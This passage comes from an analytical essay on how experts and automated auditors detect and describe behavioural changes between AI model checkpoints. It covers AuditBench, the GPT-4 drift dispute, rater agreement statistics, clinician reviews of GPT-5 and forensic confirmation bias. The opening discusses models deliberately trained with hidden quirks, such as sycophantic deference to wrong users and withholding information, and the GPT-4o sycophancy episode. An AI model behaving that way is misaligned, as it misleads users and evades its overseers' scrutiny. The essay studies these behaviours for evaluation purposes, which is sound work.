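Using ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of its runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool had another AI model write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format, so this method also relied only on outputs. Today's strongest models are well ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 and would probably do better.

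The results varied widely with the behaviour. Through conversation alone, the investigator recognised a model that withheld information to protect animals in 60 of 64 runs. It recognised a model that deferred to users even when they were wrong in only 17 of 64, although this behaviour resembles the sycophancy that made the April 2025 GPT-4o update notorious. An investigator who asks sensible questions and makes no mistakes gives such a model no errors to defer to.

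The investigator could also see the right evidence and mislabel it. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and some investigators called this sycophancy even though the summaries they received described the rising enthusiasm directly. Enthusiasm and sycophancy can look alike in a single answer. Counting praise across many answers would distinguish them, because only a sycophantic model should praise a bad plan more than a neutral question.

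A good record at auditing games is only modest evidence that someone can describe an ordinary update, because comparing two checkpoints is easier in some ways and harder in others. An expert who has the older version can ignore every oddity that both versions share. The AuditBench investigator had no earlier version to consult, and the researchers acknowledge that it might report real quirks of Llama 3.3 that they hadn't planted. Developers also don't normally train a new checkpoint to hide what changed. But the investigator knew that there was one behaviour to find, could follow up a suspicion with new questions, and wasn't penalised for nine wrong guesses. An expert reading a fixed set of answers doesn't know how many changes there are, if any, and a developer who acts on nine false reports will waste a lot of time.

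### When a change in format looks like a loss of ability

A description can also identify a real change but misjudge how deep it is. The classic example is a 2023 dispute over whether GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Many users already suspected a decline, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that some took the study as proof.

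The models had clearly changed, and the dispute was over what the changes meant. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between March and June, while repeated runs of the same version differed by 2.8% for March and 7.0% for June. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that this study and several later ones do not state the smallest change they could have detected, but that matters little here because many of the changes were very large.

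On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The researchers had asked for code only, but the June version put formatting marks around the code, which stopped it from running. Once they removed everything that wasn't code, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version still solved 52%. With only 50 problems, the improvement could be luck, but the results don't support the claim that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

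A formatting change can also create a false improvement. On questions that required several searches of Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one example, the March version had found the right answer, but the test software rejected it because it wasn't in the required format. Some of the apparent gain in reasoning probably came from following that format more often.

The hardest case to interpret was a test of prime numbers. In the first version of the study, the researchers tested GPT-4 on 500 numbers, all of them prime, and its score fell from 97.6% for the March version to 2.4% for the June version. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested both versions on 500 numbers that weren't prime. The March version called nearly all of them prime, while the June version almost never did. The critics concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the default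 guess had changed.

The study's later version used equal numbers of primes and non-primes, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two tests used very different non-primes, which may explain the apparent conflict between them. The critics excluded any number divisible by a prime below 30. The researchers drew theirs from all the non-primes between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have such a divisor. The March version often correctly labeled easy non-primes, such as numbers ending in 0 or 5. It probably had some real skill with easy numbers and answered "prime" for the rest.

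The researchers had told both versions to think step by step. The March version wrote 638 characters on average, and the June version wrote about four, enough for "yes" or "no". Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%. The best-supported description of the change is therefore "no longer shows its working when asked", which anyone could confirm from a handful of pairs. To support the much larger claim that the June version "has lost the ability to recognise primes", someone would have to show that it still failed when other prompts got it to work through the steps.

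Recent automated methods are designed to prevent this kind of mistake. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) forbids its AI auditor to call a stylistic habit a failure to follow instructions unless the model broke an explicit instruction. By that standard, the June version did fail on the programming problems, because the prompt had asked for code only.

GPT-4 could still program, but some users' software stopped working because the new version put formatting marks around its code. The correct description would have helped these users more than "worse at coding", because they would have known to remove the marks.

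## How far experts agree with one another

Counting can show whether one expert's description of a change is correct, but a second expert reading the same answers may describe a different change. The AlphaZero study couldn't test for this because Kramnik was its only expert. When researchers have asked several professionals for a simple verdict on the same chatbot answers, pairs of them have often agreed about three-quarters of the time. That is weaker agreement than it sounds, and written descriptions probably match less often.

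### Three ways to measure agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. If two clinicians label the same 100 answers as desirable or undesirable and agree on 74, their raw agreement is 74%.

Some of those matches would occur even if both clinicians chose their labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let *P*ₒ be the raw agreement and *P*ₑ the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each label. Then

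κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each clinician calls half the answers undesirable, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and raw agreement of 74% gives a kappa of 0.24/0.50 = 0.48. If each calls only 20% undesirable, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the same 74% gives a kappa of 0.06/0.32, or about 0.19.

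With the even split, at least one clinician objects to 63 answers, and both object to 37 of those. With the 80/20 split, at least one objects to 33 answers, and both object to only 7, so a developer has much less evidence about which answers are bad.

Raw agreement and kappa can differ widely. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts labelled 100 counselling dialogues as harmful or not, and the researchers compared their verdicts with a language model's. Raw agreement ranged from 77.9% to 86.8%, but chance alone would have produced somewhere between 64% and 80%. Kappa was only 0.327 to 0.387, which falls in the "fair" range (0.21 to 0.40) on a widely used scale.

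Kappa can also be low for careful raters when objections are rare. If two raters each object to 2 answers in 100, and only one of those answers is the same, they agree on 98 answers but their kappa is 0.49. Publishing the counts is safest, because readers can then calculate either measure.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, to incomplete sets of ratings, and to scales on which a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1. It is

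α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same answer and *D*ₑ is the disagreement that would remain if someone shuffled all the ratings among the answers. A negative alpha means that raters disagree more than chance would predict. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, treat 0.80 as good and 0.67 as the lowest acceptable value.

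### What clinicians concluded about GPT-5

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 responses from the new GPT-5 model and earlier models. They found fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o in all three subjects.

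| Subject of the conversation | Responses rated | Fall in undesired responses |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 507 | 42% |

The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. This is raw agreement, since OpenAI defines it as how often experts reach the same conclusion about whether a response is desirable. The company calls their reliability "fair" but gives neither a kappa nor the share of responses that each clinician rejected. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if each clinician rejected half of the responses, and between 0.09 and 0.28 if each rejected a fifth.

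OpenAI doesn't say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each response. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, doesn't include this information either, because it covers only automated tests of the August and October versions of GPT-5.

Blinding matters more here than the modest level of agreement. Suppose each clinician mislabels 15% of responses at random. Two clinicians would then agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of responses, which is about what OpenAI observed. If GPT-4o's true rate of undesired responses were 40% and GPT-5's were 20%, the clinicians would report about 43% and 29%. Random mistakes would therefore make a fall of a half look like a fall of a third. But if the clinicians knew which model was new and favored it, their mistakes could make the improvement seem larger than it was.

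These results also cover experts' verdicts rather than their descriptions. OpenAI says clinicians found the latest model more appropriate and consistent, but that description is too vague to test. Some clinicians also wrote analyses of the responses, but OpenAI doesn't report how well those analyses agreed with one another.

### Blind comparisons by other professionals

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a comparison of gpt-5-thinking, the GPT-5 model that reasons before answering, with its predecessor o3. Twenty-five people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security tried to get help with planning violent attacks. They saw anonymous responses from both models side by side and rated which was safer. They favoured gpt-5-thinking 65.1% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 63.7% to 66.5%.

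OpenAI gives no figure for agreement between these experts. It may have been unable to calculate one, because the experts created their own conversations and so may never have judged the same pair of responses. The 65.1% preference for gpt-5-thinking doesn't measure agreement, because two experts who each favour it in 65 of 100 pairs might agree on all 100 or on as few as 30.

The narrow confidence interval may also understate how much another panel's result could differ. It is about as wide as 4,450 independent judgements would produce, but there were only 25 experts. If their individual rates typically differed from the average by ten percentage points, that variation alone would make the panel's average uncertain by about four points either way, though the result would still be well above 50%.

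OpenAI calls the effect large, citing a Cohen's *h* (a measure of the difference between two proportions) of 0.61. That value comes from comparing gpt-5-thinking's 65.1% with o3's 34.9%. Comparing 65.1% with an even split gives an *h* of only about 0.31, which is between small and medium by Cohen's usual guidelines.

Microsoft's testers came closer to describing what had changed. More than 70 of the company's security and safety experts, along with automated tools, tested several checkpoints of gpt-5-thinking. They concluded that it was safer than o3 in most areas, and noted, for example, that it typically refused to write working code for cyberattacks. They also said its responses to some people in distress could be improved. The findings about cyberattacks and distress are both specific enough to test, though OpenAI doesn't say how many of the experts reached them independently.

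In later releases, OpenAI has used automated comparisons extensively. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes mental health tests in which software plays the user, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Such tests cover far more material than a panel can, but they don't show whether experts would agree with one another.

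A better source for agreement in blind comparisons is a study of professional work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, asked people from 44 occupations to compare documents, spreadsheets and other work by AI models with the same work by a human professional. Each grader's verdict scored 1 for the model, 0 for the human or 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders with scores *H*₁ and *H*₂ was

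1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|,

so a tie and a preference counted as half an agreement. The average was 70.8%, with no correction for chance. If graders had picked the model 40% of the time, the human 50% and a tie 10%, all at random, they would have scored 51%. By that invented standard, the real graders were about 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The experts spent more than an hour on the average comparison, so they hadn't rushed. Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to those models' work being easier to distinguish from a human's and less likely to win. Part of the pattern may be chance agreement, which rises when nearly everyone picks the human. But the pattern also suggests that experts will agree less about two neighbouring checkpoints, whose answers are much more alike.

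The graders also explained their choices in writing, and the researchers grouped these explanations by type. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed instructions. The 70.8% agreement covers only the choices, so two graders who both preferred the human's spreadsheet may have had different reasons.

### Why descriptions are harder to compare

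Researchers can calculate agreement directly when experts rate the same answers on the same scale. This is harder when experts write freely, because each chooses what to mention and how broadly to describe it. If one expert writes that the new version is "more cautious", another that it refers more users to a doctor, and a third that it no longer suggests doses, someone has to decide whether they have described one difference or three.

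MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research* explains why kappa doesn't suit open-ended lists of differences. Kappa requires a count of the items that both experts rejected, and nobody can count the differences that neither expert thought of. The usual alternative is any-two agreement, which is the number of items the two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. If one expert lists 12 differences and another lists 10, with 6 in common, there are 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 distinct items, and the agreement is 6/16, or 37.5%.

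That figure depends heavily on how strictly a judge matches the items. A judge who accepted only 4 of the matches would report 4/18, or 22%, while one who found 8 would report 8/14, or 57%.

Usability research is the closest field in which agreement between experts has been measured. Its experts inspect a product, or watch people use it, and list the problems they find. In *The evaluator effect* (2003), Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed eleven studies of this work and found that average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65% across the studies. Both novice and experienced evaluators disagreed substantially, about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones.

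Sauro's review, *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, collected 33 measures of agreement between evaluators, with a median of 27%. The lowest came from a study in which four teams found 162 problems in a calendar program, only one of which appeared on all four lists. The teams were largely free to choose their own methods and tasks. In studies where evaluators watched the same people using the product, the median was 59%. Organisers of an expert comparison should therefore give every expert the same model answers to read if they want to measure agreement.

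Experts can disagree even when they examine the same material. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators separately analyse the same four video recordings. The evaluators found 93 problems in total, but only 20% were found by all four and 46% were found by just one. Each evaluator then chose the ten problems they considered most severe. No problem appeared on all four of these lists, so the disagreement extended to problems the evaluators considered serious.

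Two lists can overlap very little and still both be correct. If each expert independently notices a share *p* of the real differences, and reports nothing false, the expected overlap is roughly

*p*²/(2*p* − *p*²) = *p*/(2 − *p*).

Experts who each notice half of the differences will therefore agree on only about a third of the items they list between them. By the same formula, the 27% median would correspond to each expert noticing about 43% of the problems, and the 59% median to each noticing about 74%. These estimates are rough because some problems are easier to see than others.

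A weak point in this research is how researchers decide that two evaluators have described the same problem. Sauro found only one study that explained how this was done. In an expert comparison, two people could separately match items across the experts' lists, without knowing who wrote each item, and report how often their decisions agreed.

### Estimating what both experts missed

The overlap between two experts' lists can also give a rough estimate of how many differences neither expert noticed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

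In the earlier example, the second expert found 6 of the 12 differences on the first expert's list. If that expert notices half of everything, the 10 differences on the second list should also be half of the total. The estimate is

*N* = (12 × 10)/6 = 20.

Since the two experts listed 16 differences between them, about four remain undiscovered.

The estimate is too low when some differences are much easier to see than others. Suppose two versions differ in 30 ways, of which 5 are obvious and 25 are subtle. Each expert notices all 5 obvious differences and a fifth of the subtle ones, for a total of 10. Their lists will share the 5 obvious differences and, on average, 1 subtle one. The formula gives (10 × 10)/6, or about 17, which is little more than half the true number. Shared expectations also lower the estimate, because they lead both experts to look in the same places.

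Specialists can instead make the estimate too high. A pharmacist might list 12 changes in medical content and a psychologist 10 changes in manner, with only one item in common. The formula would then give an estimate of 120 differences. If the lists had no items in common, it would give no finite estimate.

False reports also inflate the estimate. If two of the unshared items on each original list were false, the experts would have found only 10 and 8 real differences, and the estimate would fall from 20 to about 13. Decisions about which items match matter even more. Accepting 4 matches instead of 6 raises the estimate to 30, while accepting 8 lowers it to 15. The method works best after someone has tested each item on new answers and removed those that fail. Even then, with lists this short, one match more or fewer moves the estimate from 20 to about 17 or 24, so it is more useful as a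 warning that the search is incomplete than as a count.

### What disagreement can mean

Two experts may disagree because their judgement is inconsistent, and either might give a different verdict tomorrow. They may also disagree because they know different things or hold different standards. Adding raters will average out inconsistency, but averaging experts with different standards can produce a verdict that none of them would defend.

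*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians about whether chatbot responses met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because they judged the criteria met 77.0% of the time, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only about 0.37.

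Differences in leniency between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. The criteria explained another 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to individual cases. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of that remainder came from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. It could be a lot, since Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread biopsies showing abnormal cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

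Organisers should be able to reduce some disagreement by supplying missing context. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. They disagreed on only 13.4% of cases in which the medical evidence was uncertain. However, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

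In mental health, Jafari and colleagues found that experts applied different standards. After practising together for 90 minutes, three psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four models on eight qualities, without knowing which model had produced each response. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where anything below 0.40 counts as poor.

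The three psychiatrists agreed least on whether a response made the AI's limits clear (alpha = −0.203). One gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5 because they didn't explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy. Of the 170 responses this psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave 163 a 2. Each was consistently applying a different rule. One of the three told the researchers in an interview that there is no equivalent of a blood test for a good response.

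Differences in strictness matter less when each expert compares two versions. If a lenient psychiatrist rates the old version 4 and the new one 5, while a strict psychiatrist rates them 1 and 2, they disagree about how good the versions are but agree that the new one is better. Comparison doesn't help when an expert's scoring rule gives nearly every response a 2, because that expert will report no difference between versions that a colleague can easily tell apart.

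Experts can agree fairly well even in this field. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians used a detailed scoring guide to rate how chatbots handled users at risk of suicide, and their reliability was about 0.77. The guide probably helped by defining good practice in advance. But if its rules are wrong, experts who follow them carefully will agree on a wrong verdict.

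Organisers can check whether a disagreement is just inconsistency by showing each expert some of the same pairs again without telling them. Experts who contradict themselves need more examples or clearer questions. Those who repeat their verdicts but differ from their colleagues should explain their reasons, and the organisers should report both views. A pharmacist may be the only panel member able to notice a change in dosages, so keeping only majority findings could discard the most valuable one.

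Experts who agree may still be making the same mistake. Suppose two experts judge which of two checkpoints answers each question more accurately, and each expert is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 58% of questions, and 84% of the verdicts they agree on will be correct. If they make the same mistakes because the same confident errors fool them both, they will agree on every question but still be right only 70% of the time.

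When facts can settle a question, checking them is better than counting how many raters agree. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI compared people's judgements of factual claims with an automated grader's and found 75% agreement. Its staff examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did.

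## How expectation shapes what experts report

Experts may agree about a change between checkpoints only because they read the same announcement. *Justice at Risk?* describes confirmation bias as the influence of existing beliefs on how people seek, select and interpret information. This can happen to honest, careful experts without their noticing.

### How an announcement becomes a finding

Suppose a developer announces that its new medical chatbot is "more cautious" and asks a doctor to compare it with the previous version. She knows which answers are new. When both versions advise a patient to wait a week, she may read the new answer as prudent and the old one as complacent. She also knows that the training aimed for caution, so she is ready to describe any difference she notices as caution. A higher score on a safety benchmark and a colleague's remark that the new version "sends everyone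 to hospital" make that description seem more apt.

She then writes her own prompts. Because she is looking for caution, she asks the new version ten questions about chest pain, and it recommends emergency care in seven. The older version might have done the same, but she won't know unless she asks it too. Once she has found the caution she was looking for, she stops reading before the questions about children's doses, where the new version has become more careless.

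Expectations can also change the evidence when experts choose their own prompts. If the doctor believes the new version is cleverer, she may give it harder questions than she gave the old one and conclude from its mistakes that it has got worse. Or she may describe the symptoms more fully, which leads to better answers. Sending identical prompts to both versions prevents this, although her expectations still influence which prompts she sends.

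At least one of these routes was closed to Kramnik, who judged AlphaZero's games before he saw the study's other results.

### How chance supplies a theme

Two sets of answers from the same version will always differ in some way. If an expert considers *k* independent traits, and each has a probability *q* of appearing to differ by luck, the chance of at least one false difference is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

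| Traits considered | Each has a 5% chance of a false difference | Each has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% |
| 50 | 92% | over 99.9% |

The 5% column is for an expert who counts examples and applies the usual statistical test. Someone who relies on impressions probably accepts weaker evidence, though the 20% figure is only an illustration. A reader could easily consider twenty traits, such as length, warmth, humour, caution and layout, without making a list.

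Expectation then affects which false differences the expert reports. Suppose the doctor expects the new version to be better and dismisses any difference that makes it look worse. If she tests 20 traits at the 5% significance level, each has a 2.5% chance of falsely favouring the new version. She would therefore report an improvement after about 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰) of updates that had changed nothing.

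Real traits are rarely independent, because a longer answer has room for more warnings, more headings and more sympathy. If the 20 traits formed four groups of five, and the traits in each group always moved together, the chance of finding at least one false difference would fall to 19%. But each false difference would come with four others. A chance difference in length would then give the expert five apparently separate signs that the new version was more thorough.

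Stopping as soon as a difference appears makes a false finding more likely. Suppose two versions are identical, and a reader notes which answer in each pair is warmer. If she reads 100 pairs and counts only at the end, the newer version will lead by five or more about 31% of the time. If she keeps a running total and stops as soon as the newer version is five ahead, she will stop within 100 pairs about 62% of the time. She should therefore decide how many pairs to read before she starts.

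### What people saw in systems that did nothing

Researchers can isolate the effect of expectation by telling participants about a system that doesn't exist. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) asked three groups of people to unscramble words. They told one group that an AI would adjust the difficulty based on stress detected through a webcam, another that it would adjust the difficulty based on their mistakes, and the third that nothing would adjust. All three groups actually got the same 20 puzzles, with no adjustment.

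The researchers analysed results from 255 people and found no significant difference in scores between the groups. But people tended to see the adjustment they had been told about. The webcam group gave an average rating of 19.1, on a scale from 5 to 35, for how well the puzzles had adapted to their stress, compared with 16.6 for the group told about mistakes and 15.1 for the group told that nothing would adjust. The group told about mistakes gave the highest ratings for adapting to performance. An expert who has heard what an update was meant to do could make the same error.

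In the second experiment, each person attempted 40 puzzles with the imaginary webcam AI and 40 without it. The 75 people in the analysis expected to solve about 24 with the AI and 21 without, but solved about 24 either way. Afterwards, they rated their performance lower than they had expected, but by a similar amount in both conditions, so they still rated it higher with the AI.

This effect was not equally reliable in both experiments. In the first, only the group told about mistakes rated its performance significantly higher than the control group did. The webcam story did raise ratings in the second, where each person could compare the two conditions. Comparing checkpoints also invites experts to look for a contrast, so the second experiment is probably the closer parallel.

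A developer can't assume that telling testers "this version may be worse" will cancel their enthusiasm for a new model. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), participants who were told that a fake AI system would perform poorly still worked faster and did better when they believed they were using it. Kosch and colleagues had found no such gain in performance, so it is unclear how often belief changes what people do as well as what they report.

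None of these participants compared two sets of text, and most had only a few minutes with the task. An expert with fifty pairs of answers has far better evidence about what changed. But the participants also had evidence, since they could have noticed that a mistake did not lead to an easier puzzle, and they still kept their belief.

### What context did to fingerprint examiners

Forensic science has the best evidence on whether expertise protects people from misleading context. *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. For each expert, the researchers found a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing about the cases, confirmed all five matches.

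A colleague then showed each expert their old pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid train bombing case. The experts had agreed months before to take part in a test, but did not know that this was it. They had unlimited time and their usual equipment, and were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints. One expert again called the pair a match. Three now said it was definitely not a match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

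Four of the five experts changed their judgements, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. The researchers also didn't show the experts an old match without the misleading story, so ordinary inconsistency may explain some of the changes. The context was unusually strong, and a milder test produced a smaller effect. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports that examiners in another study changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

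*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found 29 studies showing confirmation bias across 14 forensic disciplines. Experience may offer little protection. Stewart and Kukucka know of only one study that directly compared experts with novices, and that study found that misleading information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as it did students.

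Their own experiment suggests how a benchmark score might affect a reader. In it, 149 members of the public compared a photograph of a criminal with three similar faces, all presumably of innocent people. Each face came with a computer's "confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84, which the researchers had assigned at random. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the face with the highest score 4.2 for similarity and the face with the lowest 3.2. But when they had to identify the criminal, they chose the three faces about equally often.

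In a second task, the researchers randomly attached a short biography to each face. Of the 84 people who named someone, 51% chose the man described as having a record of similar crimes, 26% the man described as in prison at the time, and 23% the man described as having served in the Coast Guard. The biographies changed the final choice, unlike the numbers in the first task, so being told "we trained it to be warmer" might bias an expert comparison more than seeing a table of scores. The evidence is weak, however, because the two tasks used different faces and most participants did badly on an attention check.

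Some of this should apply to experts who read chatbot answers. The fingerprint experts could not set the context aside when asked to, so telling a reader to ignore the announcement probably isn't enough. *Sequential Unmasking*, a 2008 letter, argues that expectations are most likely to distort a test when the data are ambiguous, and differences in tone are often more ambiguous than fingerprints. Experts comparing chatbot answers also have to describe the differences in words, and an announcement gives them wording they can use.

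The forensic researchers, however, gave people false or random information, whereas a developer's account of an update is often roughly right. An expert who relies on that account will therefore be right more often than the fingerprint experts were. Stewart and Kukucka point out that such a correct answer adds no evidence, because it came from the context and not from the examiner's skill. Mistakes about models are also easier to correct. A crime scene may yield only one smudged print, but anyone with access to both versions can generate another thousand answers and count how often the reported difference appears.

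### Anthropic's impressions of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes a 20-page section called "Impressions", which describes the model's character and often compares it with earlier models. The public usually learns what a new model is like by using it, but most people couldn't use this one, so Anthropic offered its staff's observations.

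The observers had a variety of roles at the company, and some had used an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. They often compared it with Claude Opus 4.6. They reported that when a user was upset, Mythos Preview acknowledged the user's feelings and asked what kind of support would help, while Opus 4.6 tended to go straight to numbered advice with bold headers. Engineers could leave Mythos Preview to work alone for hours, but some found it too slow when they worked alongside it. They also found its mistakes subtler and harder to check.

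The section includes criticism as well as praise. Staff thought the model ended conversations too early, wrote too densely and gave curt orders to the other AI agents it supervised. Reliability engineers said it often mistook correlation for causation. If they had seen only what they hoped to see, they probably would not have reported so many faults.

Even so, expectations could have influenced these reports in nearly every way. Staff knew which model they were using, tried it on their own tasks and discussed it with colleagues on Slack. They also knew it had done unusually well on other tests. Anthropic says the section includes outputs that staff found striking, revealing or amusing, so the examples can't show how the model usually behaves. Some may not come from the final checkpoint, since one excerpt shows the company's Slack bot moving to a new snapshot of the model.

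Part of the section is Mythos Preview's description of its own behaviour, which Anthropic requested after giving it access to the staff's Slack discussions about it. The model described itself as a collaborator that holds to its opinions, writes densely and has recognisable verbal habits. Different instances gave consistent answers, but this is weak confirmation because they had the same parameters and access to the same discussions. If one influential post had persuaded twenty colleagues, every instance would have found twenty people saying the same thing. Anthropic also warns that the model is "prone to telling overly crisp stories that can overlook nuance".

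A few of the comparisons are much stronger because they rest on counts. Anthropic gave four models the document that sets out how Claude should behave and asked each model 25 times whether it endorsed the document. All 25 responses from Mythos Preview included the point that a model trained on the document is a poor judge of it, as did 13 of the 25 from Opus 4.6. If both models had been equally likely to include this point, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

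Another comparison rests on uneven testing. When a user repeatedly sent only "hi", Mythos Preview often invented long stories with recurring characters, whereas Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies. But Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic had studied at scale in this way. The descriptions of earlier models came from one-off tests, so Opus 4.6 might also have told stories if someone had tested it fifty times.

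Anthropic asks readers to treat the observations as "illustrative, rather than as evidence" for or against its formal evaluations, and says that even its confident claims might not hold in another setting. That caution is right for most of the section, but its claims are still worth testing. For example, anyone with access to both models could send them 200 messages from upset users and count the numbered lists in the replies.

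Anthropic has not made the "Impressions" section a regular feature. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, both omit the section, though they include reports from pilot use. The original reason for the section no longer applied because the public could use the Fable models.

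### Keeping expectation out, and what it costs

The simplest precaution is to hide the labels. Someone other than the expert gives each version a code name, removes any mention of the model's real name, and randomises which answer appears first in each pair. Order affects even professionals' judgments. Stewart and Kukucka describe a study in which researchers shuffled a computer's list of possible fingerprint matches. Examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and declared it a match more often.

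If code names stay the same throughout, an expert who guesses early which version is newer will read everything afterwards with that guess in mind. New code names for every pair prevent this, but then the expert can describe only differences within pairs and can't build up a picture of either version. Organisers can check whether the blinding worked by asking each expert at the end which version was newer. If nine out of ten guess correctly, which would happen by luck only about 1% of the time, the blinding failed. Removing telltale formatting would hide the versions' identities better, but might also remove the change being evaluated.

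Experts should also write down their judgements before they talk to one another. Suppose each of five testers has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a new version is "colder". If they work separately, three or more will make that mistake less than 1% of the time. If the first tester posts an opinion and the other four agree, all five will be wrong 10% of the time, and the developer will see a unanimous panel. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* describes the same problem in criminal cases, where eyewitnesses who heard that a suspect had confessed often changed their identification to match.

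Testers who work alone can miss real faults that another tester's half-formed suspicion might have helped them recognise. They can still discuss their suspicions after submitting their notes, as long as someone records which observations came from the discussion.

Forensic scientists have developed a way to give examiners context without letting it influence their first judgement. In linear sequential unmasking, as *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains, examiners first study the evidence from the crime scene without seeing the suspect's sample, then document any change they make after seeing it. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* discusses how to order the rest of the information by how relevant, objective and potentially biasing it is. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*,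 provide a worksheet for real cases. An expert comparison could use four stages:

1. The expert reads the prompts and the coded answers, then lists every difference and gives a level of confidence for each.
2. The organisers reveal the settings and system prompts, and the expert revises the list without deleting anything.
3. The organisers reveal which version is newer and what the developer meant to change. The expert searches again and marks any additions.
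4. Benchmark results and colleagues' notes come last, and the expert records any further change of mind.

*Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* sets out a mathematical distinction that explains why the settings come before the training goal. Here, *E* is the answers the expert read, *H* is the claim that the newer version is more cautious, and *A* is the alternative that it isn't. Information is task-relevant if it changes P(*E* | *H*) or P(*E* | *A*). A limit on answer length is task-relevant because it makes the answers more likely to omit warnings, whether or not the model has changed. The training goal makes *H* more plausible before the expert reads any answers, but it has much less effect on what answers to expect if *H* is true.

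An expert who combines what they expected with what they saw in the answers can make a developer count the same information twice. Suppose the developer already thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that training made the checkpoint more cautious, and the answers are three times as likely if it did as if it didn't. The odds should rise to 12 to 1. But if the expert has read the announcement, starts from the same 4 to 1 odds and reports 12 to 1, a developer who treats that figure as fresh evidence from the answers will arrive at 48 to 1.

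The main objection to withholding context is that it can make experts worse at their job. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* notes that investigators often need background information to decide how someone died. Similarly, an expert may not recognise a refusal as a fault without knowing what the developer intended. Hints about what to compare also helped people tell image generators apart.

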